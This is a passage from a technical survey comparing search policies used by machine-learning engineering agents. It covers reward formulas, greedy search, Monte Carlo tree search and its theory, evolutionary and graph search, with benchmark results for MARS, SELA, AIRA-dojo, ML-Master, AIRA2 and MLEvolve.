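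*R*(*v*) = *G*(*v*) × [*t*(*v*) / *L*(*v*)]^*w*, with *w* = −0.07,

where *t*(*v*) is the running time and *L*(*v*) is the time limit. Because *w* is negative, a shorter run has a larger factor. A program that uses the whole limit has a factor of 1, one that uses half has 1.05, and one that uses a quarter has 1.10. Chen and colleagues describe this as a penalty for slow programs, but in practice it is a bonus for fast ones, and the reward can exceed 1.

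Suppose the limit in the five-run example is four hours, and the 0.85 program took one hour while the 0.8501 program took all four. The faster program's reward would be 1.10 and the slower program's 1.00, so the search would favour the faster one despite its slightly lower score. A one-hour program would need a score of only about 0.8445 to match the four-hour program's reward.

That trade-off between score and speed depends on the range of scores. If the sixth run's score of 0.50 had widened the range, a one-hour program would need a score of only 0.818 to earn the same reward as the four-hour program at 0.8501. One bad candidate would have made speed count for far more, even though neither program had changed.

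The formula and the value of *w* come from MnasNet, a 2019 method for designing neural networks for mobile phones, where the network's speed was part of the goal. MLE-bench does not count speed in its final ranking, so faster code helps only by leaving time for more experiments. At the end, MARS therefore returns the candidate with the best validation score, regardless of its running time.

Chen and colleagues tested the time factor on the 22 Lite tasks. Performance fell both when they removed it (*w* = 0) and when they strengthened it (*w* = −0.15). They attribute the second drop to the search favouring trivial, fast programs. With the default setting, 19.5% of the candidates improved on the best validation score so far, compared with 16.1% without the time factor. The uncertainties are 1.5 and 1.3 points, so the 3.4-point difference is suggestive but could be due to chance. The measure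 also excludes the size of each improvement, and many small improvements may add up to less than a few large ones.

On the full benchmark, MARS did much better than the two open-source agents that Chen and colleagues ran on the same hardware for 24 hours, with three runs per task:

| Agent | Medal rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Medal rate, Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1% | 32.4% |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4% | 37.8% |
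| MARS | 43.1% | 56.0% |

These margins are too large to be luck, but other parts of MARS may account for most of them. MARS also divides its programs into modules, looks up model designs on the web and keeps a memory of lessons from earlier runs. Removing the memory caused a drastic drop on the Lite tasks. MARS is clearly economical too. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a four-hour version had a medal rate of 28.4% and spent $9.60 per competition on model fees, while AIRA-dojo had a medal rate of 24.4% and spent $39.00 over 24 hours. But this comparison is also between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the time factor contributes.

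Rewarding speed can also discourage a useful edit, such as the longer training that earned AIRA2 its bronze medal in the chemistry run. Under MARS's formula, the earlier 15-minute version would have a factor of 1.29, compared with 1 for a program that used all nine hours. The longer run would need a considerably better rescaled score to match the shorter run's reward.

### What the number leaves out

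Every formula reduces a run to one number, and Du and colleagues criticise most search methods for passing only that number up the tree. A misspelt file name, which takes a minute to fix, and a model that cannot fit in memory both give a reward of −1. The reward doesn't identify which part of the program failed or show whether a repair is worth attempting.

Reducing a successful run to a single score also discards information. Suppose two programs each average 0.85 over five folds, but one scores between 0.84 and 0.86 on every fold and the other ranges from 0.75 to 0.95. The second average is much less certain, yet both programs get the same reward. The average also doesn't show where a model goes wrong. In the moderation task, a model might do very well on the advertising rule and no better than guessing on another.

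The logs contain some of the information that the reward omits, and the harness can pass them to the backbone as text. MARS also requires each program to calculate which input features are associated with large errors on the validation data and print the result. One call to the language model summarises these findings and the course of training. Another compares the new program with the best one so far and produces a lesson that states the change, its apparent effect and a rule for later edits.

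In a task on detecting cancer in tissue images, for example, MARS combined two models and scored 0.976, although one of them had scored 0.982 alone. The reward shows only that the combination was slightly worse. From the logs, the agent noticed that one model had learned much faster than the other and concluded that equal weighting had diluted the better model's predictions. Its lesson was to avoid simple averages of models that differ greatly in quality. A search guided only by the score might have stopped combining models.

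Such explanations can be wrong. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check 3,611 lessons, and it judged that 88% attributed the change in score to the right cause. People who inspected 20 of the lessons accepted 90%. Neither check reran the programs with individual changes removed, so the figures show only how often the explanations fit the code and logs, not how often they are true.

The text also reaches only the backbone, which may respond to widely varying fold scores by proposing a more stable model. The search policy still chooses the next candidate from the stored rewards, so it treats the two programs with an average of 0.85 as equally good.

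## Choosing the next candidate: greedy search and Monte Carlo tree search

Once the candidates have scores, the search policy picks one to edit. AIDE's greedy rule has no settings to tune, and it uses no runs to improve programs that score worse than the current best.

### How an early leader holds on to the search

Greedy search picks the candidate with the best score, regardless of how many edits it has already tried on each one, so it keeps editing the leader even after fifty failed edits in a row.

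Suppose that in the moderation task the 0.70 program uses logistic regression and cannot get past 0.72, however the agent edits it. The 0.64 draft trains a language model on the comments, and three good edits would raise its score to 0.67, 0.69 and then 0.78. Greedy search never makes the first edit, because 0.64 is less than 0.70. Even if it did, the new program would score only 0.67, and the search would return to the best program. To reach 0.78, the agent has to edit a lower-scoring program three times in a row. The 0.72 program is a local optimum because no small change improves it, although much better programs exist elsewhere.

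AIDE's initial drafts and its repairs of broken candidates in other branches give it some protection against getting stuck. A large edit can also replace the logistic regression outright, so how often greedy search gets stuck depends on how large the backbone model's edits are. Chi, Lin and colleagues (2024) suggest in *SELA* that local optima are the likely reason for AIDE's weaker results in their experiments, but they did not test this.

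Switching away from the leading program also has a drawback. If the 0.70 program can still be improved, each run on another branch delays that improvement, and a run may take hours. Researchers call this tradeoff the exploration-exploitation dilemma, and Monte Carlo tree search is one way to handle it.

### The four steps of Monte Carlo tree search

The usual selection formula for MCTS comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They started from a gambler's problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with different, unknown average payouts and wants to lose as little as possible while finding out which is best. An existing rule called UCB1 tells the gambler to play the machine with the highest value of

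average payout so far + √(2 ln *t* / *s*),

where *t* is the total number of plays and *s* is the number of plays on that machine. The square root works as a margin of error. For independent payouts between 0 and 1, the chance that a machine's true average lies above this sum is at most 1/*t*⁴. UCB1 thus rates each machine by roughly the best average that the evidence still allows, and a machine with few plays has a wide margin.

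Kocsis and Szepesvári applied this rule at every node of a tree, treating the node's children as the slot machines, and called the result UCT, for "UCB applied to trees". The method was attractive because it could save work. If a search can skip half the options at every level, looking ahead ten levels takes less than a thousandth of the effort.

In a search over programs, the root is an empty program and its children are the drafts. One round of MCTS has four steps:

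1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the harness computes the UCT value of each child and moves to the child with the highest value. It repeats this down the tree until it reaches a candidate that may still receive new children.
2. **Expansion.** The backbone applies an operator, such as improve, to that candidate and writes a child.
3. **Evaluation.** The harness runs the child and turns the execution feedback into a reward *R*.
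4. **Backpropagation.** The harness passes *R* up the tree. For the child and each of its ancestors, it adds 1 to the visit count *N* and then updates the average reward *Q* to *Q* + (*R* − *Q*)/*N*.

The value in the first step is

UCT(*v*) = *Q*(*v*) + *c*·√(ln *N*(parent) / *N*(*v*)).

Here *Q*(*v*) is the average reward of candidate *v* and all its descendants, and *N*(*v*) is the number of rewards in that average. *N*(parent) is the visit count of *v*'s parent, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant *c* sets the weight of the bonus. A larger *c* spreads the runs more widely instead of concentrating them on the branches with the best averages. In UCB1, *c* is √2.

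### A worked choice between three branches

For example, a parent might have nine visits and three branches, A, B and C. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.20, so the square roots for A, B and C are 0.66, 0.86 and 1.48.

| Branch | Average reward | Visits | UCT at *c* = 0.1 | UCT at *c* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 5 | 0.766 | 0.866 |
| B | 0.62 | 3 | 0.706 | 0.834 |
| C | 0.50 | 1 | 0.648 | 0.871 |

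At *c* = 0.1, the search selects A. At *c* = 0.25, it narrowly selects C, but C's average comes from a single run, so the next result can change the choice. If C's next child has a reward of 0.30, C's average falls to 0.40 over two visits, its UCT value drops to 0.668, and the search returns to A, whose UCT value is now 0.870. If the child's reward is 0.80 instead, C's average rises to 0.65 and its UCT value to 0.918, so the search stays with C.

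The search has set C aside without deleting it. C's bonus grows whenever the parent gains a visit elsewhere, so the search will eventually select C again. But the bonus grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the parent's visit count. If the averages of A and B held steady, the search would not return to C until the parent had about 75 visits, which means some 65 further candidates. At 20 candidates a day, that would take more than three days, so an agent with a 24-hour limit would run out of time first.

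With the original constant of √2, by contrast, C would have the highest value even after the reward of 0.30, at 1.92 against 1.86 for B and 1.66 for A. That much exploration makes sense when trials number in the thousands and each takes little compute.

MCTS also differs from greedy search in ranking branches by their average reward rather than looking for the single best program. Suppose three candidates in one branch have rewards of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.95, for an average of 0.65, and three in another have 0.70 each. If both branches have had equal visits, MCTS chooses the second, although the best program is in the first. This looks like a drawback when the agent submits only one program, but one lucky score affects an average less than a maximum. In an earlier experiment that Kocsis and Szepesvári describe, combining averages with maximum values worked better than using the maximum alone.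 A 2008 version of MCTS for single-player games adds a term for how much a node's results might deviate from their average. This should also suit program search, which has no opponent.

### SELA: pipeline stages as levels of the tree

SELA, an agent built by Chi and colleagues, searches a different kind of tree. Each node is an instruction, and a path from the root down is the plan for a complete program. Before the search begins, SELA gives the backbone a description of the dataset and tells it to list at least five ideas for each stage of the work, such as data preparation, feature engineering and model training. Each level of the tree corresponds to one stage, so a path might combine "measure the change between consecutive frames" with "train a support vector machine". Data Interpreter, a language-model agent within SELA, turns the path into code, runs it and returns a validation score.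 SELA saves the code for each stage and reuses it when a new path begins with the same instructions as an old one. This saves money and keeps the backbone from writing the same stage differently each time.

Ordinary UCT divides by zero for a child with no visits, and by convention the search tries every such child before returning to any sibling. With five feature ideas, it would do five full training runs before comparing any models. Chi and colleagues wanted to reach the choice of model sooner because that choice often matters most, so they replaced the visit count of an untried node with a constant, 0.8, and set *c* to 1.4.

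The published log of a search on recognising the phases of hand gestures shows this effect. When one of the feature ideas had two visits, its only tested child had a score of 0.637. The modified formula gives that child a value of 0.637 + 1.4·√(ln 2 / 1) = 1.80. An untried sibling has an average of 0 and a value of 1.4·√(ln 2 / 0.8) = 1.30. The search therefore chose the tested child and continued below it to the ensemble stage while its four siblings remained untried, whereas ordinary UCT would have tried all four first.

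In the same log, exploration helped slightly. The first complete program scored 0.686, and programs built on four different feature ideas then scored 0.642, 0.600, 0.599 and 0.516. The best program of the search scored 0.694 and came from adding a support vector machine to the idea that had started at 0.599. A policy that always followed the best feature idea would have pursued the one that scored 0.642 instead. However, the gain over the first program was only 0.009 on the validation data and 0.011 on the test data, and the search did not reach the fifth feature idea in ten rounds.

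Chi and colleagues compared SELA with four other systems on 20 tabular datasets, 13 for classification and 7 for predicting numbers. All the language-model agents used DeepSeek V2.5 and ran three times per dataset. SELA had ten rounds of search and AIDE had ten iterations. AutoGluon and Auto-sklearn are conventional AutoML systems. The average score in the table converts every metric to a scale where higher is better, while a lower rank is better.

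| System | Datasets on which SELA won | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon | 65% | 53.2 | 4.4 |
| Auto-sklearn | 75% | 46.1 | 7.6 |
| AIDE | 75% | 47.1 | 7.8 |
| Data Interpreter | 80% | 47.4 | 8.8 |
| SELA | – | 53.3 | 4.8 |

SELA's 65% win rate against AutoGluon overstates its advantage. The win rate compares each system's best run, and SELA had three runs per dataset while AutoGluon, which is deterministic, had one. If we average SELA's three runs instead, AutoGluon is ahead on 12 of the 20 datasets in the published scores. The overall averages, 53.3 and 53.2, are practically the same.

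The result against AIDE is more reliable. Each agent had three runs, and SELA wins on 15 datasets whether we compare best or average scores. But SELA also plans each stage separately and writes its code in several steps, which costs about five cents per dataset, compared with one cent for AIDE. The comparison therefore tests both a different search policy and a more expensive way of writing programs.

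Chi and colleagues ran an ablation on six datasets to separate the effect of SELA's pool of ideas from the effect of its tree search. They kept the pool but picked from it at random. The average score was 56.4 for Data Interpreter alone, 58.6 with random picks and 60.9 with MCTS, so about half of the improvement came from having a varied list of ideas and the other half from using the tree to choose among them. The datasets were the first two of each type in alphabetical order, which rules out a convenient selection, but six datasets with no published margins of error are weak evidence for a difference of 2.3 points. SELA's score varied more with the backbone model, from 57.9 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.3 with GPT-4o.

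SELA's design limits its flexibility because the search can only recombine ideas that the backbone generated before any results were available. If a run reveals that the labels contain errors, the search cannot try cleaning them unless that step was in the original list of ideas.

### AIRA-dojo: the validation score in place of a playout

Toledo and colleagues kept complete programs as nodes and changed less of the algorithm. The harness has no playouts to average, so it passes each new candidate's rescaled validation score to every ancestor. The worked example uses their value of *c*, 0.25.

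Whenever the search reaches a candidate without children, the harness applies the operator five times and runs all five results. It never edits that parent again, since only candidates without children qualify. This strictly limits how many edits go to an early leader. A greedy policy may edit one program fifty times, but this one has to move on to a descendant or another branch after five. The drawback is that even an excellent parent gets only five edits. If all five fail, the search has to continue from one of the failures or leave the branch.

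The rule also affects which prompts the agent receives. AIRA-dojo requests a substantial extension only for a candidate that already has five children. Taken literally, the two published rules mean that the greedy agent receives this request when it improves a program, but the MCTS agent never does. Changing the search policy can therefore change the edits, even when both agents have the same operators.

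The value of *c* seems to matter little here. Toledo and colleagues tried 0, 0.25 and 0.75 with AIDE's operators and found only marginal differences in the medal rate.

### ML-Master: several branches at once

MCTS works in sequence because each selection depends on the result of the last evaluation. When training runs last hours, a harness can save a lot of time by running several candidates at once. But if three workers query the tree before any new result arrives, the formula uses the same visit counts for all three and selects the same candidate.

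ML-Master, Liu and colleagues' agent, avoids this by assigning the workers to different branches. All workers first write drafts. The harness then picks the drafts with the highest UCT values, and each worker runs its own selection, expansion, evaluation and backpropagation below one of them. A worker that finishes its branch returns to the root and takes the child with the highest UCT value among those that no other worker is using. Liu and colleagues ran three workers and used separate rules to decide when a branch was finished.

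Keeping workers in separate branches adds exploration beyond what the UCT formula produces. In the three-branch example, three workers would occupy A, B and C at the same time, whatever the value of *c*. Until a branch ended, the UCT values would affect only the choices inside each branch. This guards well against focusing too soon on an early leader, but three separate greedy searches, one per draft, would too.

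Liu and colleagues ran ML-Master three times on all 75 MLE-bench tasks, with a 12-hour limit per task. They ran AIDE once on the same tasks. Both agents used DeepSeek-R1.

| Measure | AIDE, one run | ML-Master, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Medal rate, all tasks | 14.7% | 29.3% |
| Low complexity | 27.3% | 48.5% |
| Medium complexity | 7.9% | 20.2% |
| High complexity | 13.3% | 24.4% |
| Valid submissions | 78.6% | 93.3% |

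ML-Master won medals in about 22 competitions on average and AIDE in 11. AIDE's figure comes from a single run, which makes it a shaky baseline, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap that size. The cause is much less clear because the agents differ in at least four ways. ML-Master has a different search policy, feeds results from parallel branches into the backbone model's reasoning, has its own debugging rules, and runs three workers at once. Three workers can evaluate up to three times as many candidates in the same time, which could raise the medal rate under any policy. Liu and colleagues published no ablations with these results.

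Fewer failed submissions account for only a small part of ML-Master's lead over AIDE in medal rate. According to the table, AIDE failed to produce a valid submission for about 16 of the 75 tasks and ML-Master for about 5. If AIDE had submitted as reliably as ML-Master and won medals at its usual rate on the extra submissions, its medal rate would have been about 17%.

The AIDE baseline may also have been weak. It scored 27.3% on the low-complexity tasks, well below the 39.8% that Toledo and colleagues measured for AIDE with the same backbone. Their purely greedy agent with AIRA-dojo's operators reached 45.5%, three points below ML-Master's 48.5%. Their agents had faster hardware and twice as much time, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the small gap makes it hard to attribute most of ML-Master's lead over AIDE to tree search.

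### What remains of the guarantee

UCT's reputation rests partly on a theorem by Kocsis and Szepesvári, who concluded that the probability of choosing the wrong option at the root falls to zero as the number of trials grows. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still presents eventual convergence as a guarantee of the method. The theorem assumes a fixed number of options at each node, a fixed maximum depth, rewards between 0 and 1, and no limit on the number of trials. An agent that edits programs can rescale its rewards to fit this range, but the other conditions are harder to meet.

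*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) points out a gap in the proof. Unlike a slot machine's payouts, a branch's rewards don't come from a fixed distribution, because they depend on choices further down the tree that the search is still revising. UCT's logarithmic bonus is justified only if the average rewards still settle very quickly, and they probably don't. The paper proves convergence for a different bonus, proportional to *N*(parent)^¼ / √*N*(*v*), which grows faster with the parent's visits. In the three-branch example with a constant of 0.25, the search would still choose C and then A, but it would return to C when the parent had about 34 visits instead of about 75.

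Even the repaired theorem describes what happens after very many trials. In experiments on artificial games, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that the number of trials needed grew roughly as *B*^(*D*/2), where *B* is the number of moves at each position and *D* is the depth of the tree. With eight moves and eight levels, that is on the order of 4,000 trials, which would take more than six months at 20 training runs a day. If AIRA-dojo evaluates 20 candidates in a day, five at a time, it expands the tree four times. The first expansion produces the drafts, so the harness uses the UCT formula for only three expansions. Lighter tasks allow many more, but rarely thousands.

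In the worst case, UCT is far slower than the games suggest. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* proves that on some trees its losses grow at least as fast as exp(exp(*D*)), where *D* is the depth of the tree. The long wait for branch C suggests why. If good programs lie behind poor first results at several levels, the search has to wait at each level for the logarithm to grow, and these waits compound.

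Drifting rewards cause problems much sooner. ML-Master, for example, gives a quality point only for a new overall record. If the first branch produces scores of 0.70, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.80, each is a record and earns a point. If a second branch then produces 0.72, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.80, it matches or beats the first branch at every step but earns nothing, because none of its scores exceeds 0.80. Leaving aside the points for debugging and for completing an improvement process, the first branch averages 1 and the second 0. The formula then favors the first branch only because it came first, which is the kind of bias toward an early leader that MCTS was supposed to prevent.

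The drift in rescaled scores can also change which branch the search selects. At *c* = 0.25, branch C in the example beats A if C's average is less than 0.205 below A's, and the actual gap is 0.20. If the range between the best and worst scores had been 5% narrower, the gap would have been 0.21 and the search would have chosen A. The score of the worst program in the tree, which may be in an unrelated branch, can therefore change a close selection. The search in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* scores candidates by rank instead, which removes this dependence on extreme values. It also applies UCB1 to all candidates at once instead of descending the tree.

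A backbone can always propose another edit to a program, whereas a chess position has a finite list of legal moves. A search that had to try every child before going deeper would therefore never get past the drafts, so each agent imposes a limit. SELA is limited to its list of ideas and AIRA-dojo to its five children. MARS, the agent of Chen and colleagues, closes a working candidate after a set number of attempted improvements, and permits new drafts when the best score has not improved for a certain number of working programs. These limits make the search practical, but a guarantee of finding the best option now covers only the edits that the backbone happened to propose, however many times the search visits them.

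UCT's objective also doesn't quite fit this task. UCB1 limits the total loss from trying inferior options, but an agent that submits one program at the end loses only time by running bad ones along the way. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice even for the step-by-step decision problems where it became popular.

The formula is still a reasonable rule of thumb for spreading a few dozen runs over several branches. But the theory gives no reason to expect it to beat a simpler one, such as making at most five edits to any program, so only experiments can show whether it does.

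### When more search gives worse answers

Experiments on language-model reasoning suggest that tree search may not improve steadily with more computation, which would make a weak guarantee matter more. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama2-7B, solve problems one line at a time, using tree search to choose among possible next lines. A separately trained network estimated how promising each partial solution was. The search followed AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose selection formula resembles UCT but weights the exploration bonus by the probability the model assigns to each option.

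The team measured accuracy at three budgets on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and Game24, where the solver combines four numbers to make 24. They also tested a modified search called ReSCALE.

| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero-style | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
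| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the AlphaZero-style search did worse with the large budget than with the small one, although it generated at least eight times as much text. It scored 53.6%, about the same as the 53.4% the model scored by writing 32 independent solutions and keeping the one the second network rated highest, which took about a fifth of the computation. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the trees behind wrong answers and found that the search had concentrated its visits on a few options and rarely explored the others. Because the search favoured the most visited option at the end, extra computation reinforced the early choice.

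ReSCALE replaces the formula at the root with sequential halving. Given eight options and 24 trials, it runs three rounds of eight trials, starting with one trial per option. It then drops the worse half and gives the remaining four options two trials each, then drops half again and gives the last two four trials each. Because each round splits its trials equally, no option can take up most of the early rounds. ReSCALE also adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the model's preferences when it ranks the options, so that the starting set varies without repeating an option. On GSM8K with 50 trials per step, ReSCALE's accuracy was 60.1%. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points without sequential halving and by 1.7 points without the Gumbel noise.

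These results come from an old, small model solving short problems, and a network estimated the scores inside the tree, whereas a machine-learning agent runs its programs to score them. The results therefore don't prove that tree search over programs has the same fault. But both kinds of search use a formula that rewards early success and a score that only approximates the real goal. When Toledo and colleagues extended their runs to 90 hours, their MCTS agent's medal rate began to fall after about 50 hours, which they attributed to overfitting to the validation score.

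Sequential halving would be easy to try in this field, with drafts as the options and training runs as the trials, but it requires knowing the number of trials in advance. A machine-learning agent has a set number of hours, and how many programs it can run in that time is unknown. The harness would therefore have to set the rounds by time, and a branch of slow programs would get fewer attempts before the weaker half of the branches is dropped.

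## Populations, recombination and graphs

In greedy search and MCTS, each edit starts from one program's code. Suppose one branch of the moderation search finds a better text model and another finds a useful feature. The harness can describe the feature in a prompt for the first branch, as ML-Master does, but the backbone must then rewrite the feature from that description. Evolutionary search can give the backbone both programs and have it write a third that combines them.

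### A population in place of a tree

Evolutionary search keeps a population, a set of candidates that can all serve as parents. Toledo and colleagues built a simple version for AIRA-dojo, with a population of fixed size. Once the first drafts exist, it repeats four steps:

1. Draw a parent at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to its fitness, which here is its rescaled validation score.
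2. If the parent is broken, apply debug until it works or reaches the limit on repairs.
3. With a fixed probability, apply improve, which corresponds to mutation in biology. Otherwise, draw a second parent and apply crossover.
4. Run the child and put it in the population in place of the candidate with the lowest fitness.

In a tree, two branches never rejoin after they split, but crossover can combine them. In the earlier example of a local optimum, the leading program used logistic regression and a weaker draft trained a language model on the comments. A crossover could keep both approaches by giving the language model's predictions to the logistic regression as an extra feature.

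The random draws also give weaker candidates some edits without visit counts or an exploration bonus. But while MCTS eventually returns to a branch that starts badly, a fixed-size population drops its weakest program as soon as the next child arrives. A program that starts badly but could improve may therefore be removed before the agent has edited it once.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Language-model agents used this kind of search in mathematics before machine-learning engineering. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (short for "searching in the function space") pairs a language model that writes programs with an evaluator that scores them. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it to surpass the best known results on important problems. One test was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number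 of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. According to *Materials science in the era of large language models*, the language model's task is to combine aspects of the best programs so far, which amounts to crossover.

IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes an implementation of FunSearch in which evolution changes only a small part of the program. People write the solver, and the language model writes a priority function that guides it towards better solutions. A poor priority function wastes time but cannot produce a false result, because the fixed solver enforces the rules. Most machine-learning agents lack this protection because the program they edit often includes the code that computes its score.

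AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's later system, can edit code in any programming language. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts. A generator changes some of the better programs in the population, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the results. The user also provides instructions and a first program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct programs with high scores enter the database, and that the system balances their scores against their variety.

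In an island model, several separate populations evolve side by side, so one successful program cannot displace all the others at once. In the FunSearch implementation that IAIFI describes, the harness periodically removes the worst islands and refills them from the remaining islands. MAP-Elites instead sorts programs into bins by traits such as length or complexity and keeps the best program in each bin, so a short program competes only with other short programs.

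In mathematics, a program can often check a construction exactly, for example by testing whether any three chosen points lie on a line. A machine-learning agent has only a noisy validation score that may take hours to compute, so it can evaluate far fewer children and gets less information about each one.

### Drawing parents by rank

With so few children, it matters a good deal which candidates become parents. In AIRA2, Hambardzumyan and colleagues draw them by rank instead of by score. If *N* candidates are in order and the best has rank 1, the probability of drawing candidate *i* is

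*p*(*i*) = (*N* − *r*ᵢ + 1)^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ (*N* − *r*ⱼ + 1)^(1/*T*),

where *r*ᵢ is the candidate's rank and *T*, the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours the best. As *T* approaches 0, the rule becomes greedy search.

With five candidates, the numbers in brackets are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. AIRA2 uses *T* = 0.2, which raises them to the fifth power and gives weights of 3,125, 1,024, 243, 32 and 1. The total is 4,425, so the best candidate has a 71% chance of becoming the parent. The table compares this rule with draws based on scores, using five invented AUCs for the moderation task. The rescaled columns assume that the search has evaluated only these five programs.

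| Score | Raw scores | Rescaled scores | Rescaled, if the last score were 0.10 | Ranks, *T* = 1 | Ranks, *T* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21.3% | 37.5% | 26.3% | 33.3% | 70.6% |
| 0.68 | 20.7% | 29.2% | 25.4% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| 0.66 | 20.1% | 20.8% | 24.6% | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.64 | 19.5% | 12.5% | 23.7% | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.61 | 18.5% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | 0.02% |

Raw scores hardly distinguish the best program from the worst. On a task that measures error, the worst program would even have the highest score unless the harness converted the scores first. Rescaling helps, but one very bad program leaves the other four with almost equal scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose ranks because they stay the same in both cases and on any scale.

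The drawback is that ranks discard the size of each gap, as the rewards in ML-Master and MLEvolve do.

The temperature's effect also depends on population size. With 50 candidates and *T* = 0.2, the best candidate has only an 11% chance of being drawn, and the top ten share 73%. A temperature that is nearly greedy among the first few drafts therefore spreads edits much more widely if the population grows. In the chemistry run described earlier, AIRA2 took its data-preparation method from a much weaker program, which a strictly greedy rule would never have drawn.

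### Eight workers and one population

AIRA2 runs eight workers, each with its own GPU, and uses steady-state evolution. As soon as a worker finishes, the harness adds its program to the population and gives the worker a new parent, or two for crossover. A generational evolutionary search would start eight edits and wait for all of them to finish before choosing the next parents. If seven edits took one hour and the eighth took nine, seven GPUs would each sit idle for eight hours, wasting 56 of the 72 GPU-hours.

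Random draws suit this arrangement because, unlike plain UCT, they can send workers to different parents before any new result arrives. Two workers may still draw the same parent, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues see this as useful because the agent tries several different edits of a promising program before any of their results arrive.

One experiment tested whether evolution helps by comparing AIRA2 with a version that makes independent attempts. Each worker in that version writes a program from scratch, submits it and starts again with no memory of the last attempt. At the end, the harness picks the program with the best score on held-out validation data. All versions used Gemini 3.0 Pro, with three runs on each of the 30 tasks in MLE-bench-30. The table gives average percentile ranks.

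| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs, evolution | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight GPUs, independent attempts | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Four GPUs, evolution | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One GPU, evolution | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Independent attempts almost stopped improving after the first day, while evolution gained another four points. By 72 hours, eight GPUs without evolution were less than two points ahead of one GPU with it. Medal rates at 72 hours show a similar gap, 61.1% against 47.1%. Each percentile average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, but much of that error probably comes from some tasks being hard for every version. The comparison is therefore likely to be more reliable than the standard errors suggest, especially at 72 hours.

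However, the experiment removes more than evolution. Workers that start afresh each time cannot build on earlier programs, so greedy search with eight workers might also have beaten them easily. The result is good evidence for building on earlier work, but it doesn't show that random draws by rank or crossover are better than always editing the leader. Toledo and colleagues compared evolution with greedy search, using AIDE's operators for both, and found no advantage for evolution.

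The number of workers also matters. With 24 GPU-hours in total, eight workers running for three hours each scored slightly higher than one running for 24 hours (59.9 against 56.8). The gap grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. This is surprising because a single worker has every earlier result available before it starts the next edit. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that parallel workers explore more widely and so avoid local optima.

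They also fitted a formula to runs with one, two, four and eight workers. For *W* workers and *t* hours, the predicted percentile rank is

*P* = 100·*g* / (*g* + 1), with *g* = 0.973 · log(2.631*t* + 1) · log(4.854*W* + 1),

where the published averages fit if the logarithms are to base 10. With a fixed budget of *C* = *W*·*t* GPU-hours, *P* is highest when 2.631*t* equals 4.854*W*, which gives *W* = √(0.542·*C*). That means about four workers for 24 GPU-hours and ten for 192. The formula fits well overall (*R*² = 0.98), but it predicts a gain of about four points from doubling four workers to eight at 24 hours, and the measured gain was 0.6. At 72 hours, four workers did as well as eight. The advice to use ten or more therefore rests on the formula rather than on any run.

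### Edges that carry ideas

Monte Carlo graph search keeps the tree and its UCT formula but lets a branch use information from the rest of the search. *AutoMLGen* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to machine-learning engineering, and the same group later built the agent MLEvolve.

The graph has two kinds of edge. A primary edge runs from parent to child, as in an ordinary tree. A reference edge runs to the child from any other candidate that the backbone consulted while writing it. Rewards travel up the primary edges only. If a program in branch B borrows a loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise) from branch A and sets a record, the harness updates B's ancestors but not A's average. Otherwise, one run would count as a visit to two branches, and A's average would include programs that do not descend from it. But A gets no credit for the loss function it supplied,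 so UCT may give too few visits to the branch that helps the others most.

Both agents can write a new program in four ways:

- Primary expansion uses only the parent, as in MCTS.
- Intra-branch evolution adds the most recent programs in the same branch, so the backbone can see which changes helped and which failed.
- Cross-branch reference adds the best programs from across the search.
- Multi-branch aggregation takes the best work from several branches and starts a new branch at the root.

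MLEvolve uses the last three only when a branch or the whole search has stopped improving. In a task to identify birds from sound recordings, one branch stalled while using a loss function that treated present and absent species alike. Most of the 19 species are absent from any one recording, so easy negative cases dominated the training. The agent copied a loss function from another branch that gives those cases much less weight, making a small edit. In another step on the same task, it started a new branch combining an image network, a sound filter and a cross-validation scheme from different branches.

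Aggregation can save edits. Four branches form six pairs, so putting each pair in its own prompt takes six edits, while a single prompt can include all four branches. Du and colleagues prove a general version of this. But their proof is only about which branches appear in the same prompt, and a backbone may make poor use of four programs at once.

### From exploration to an elite list

MLEvolve also changes how it selects parents during a run. By default, in a 12-hour search:

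- For the first six hours, the harness always uses UCT. The exploration constant falls in stages from √2 to a minimum of 0.5 as the search proceeds.
- Between six and about 8.4 hours, the chance of using UCT falls from 100% to 20%.
- After that, the harness ignores the tree 80% of the time and draws from the three best programs found anywhere. Their weights are 1, ½ and ⅓, which give chances of 55%, 27% and 18%.

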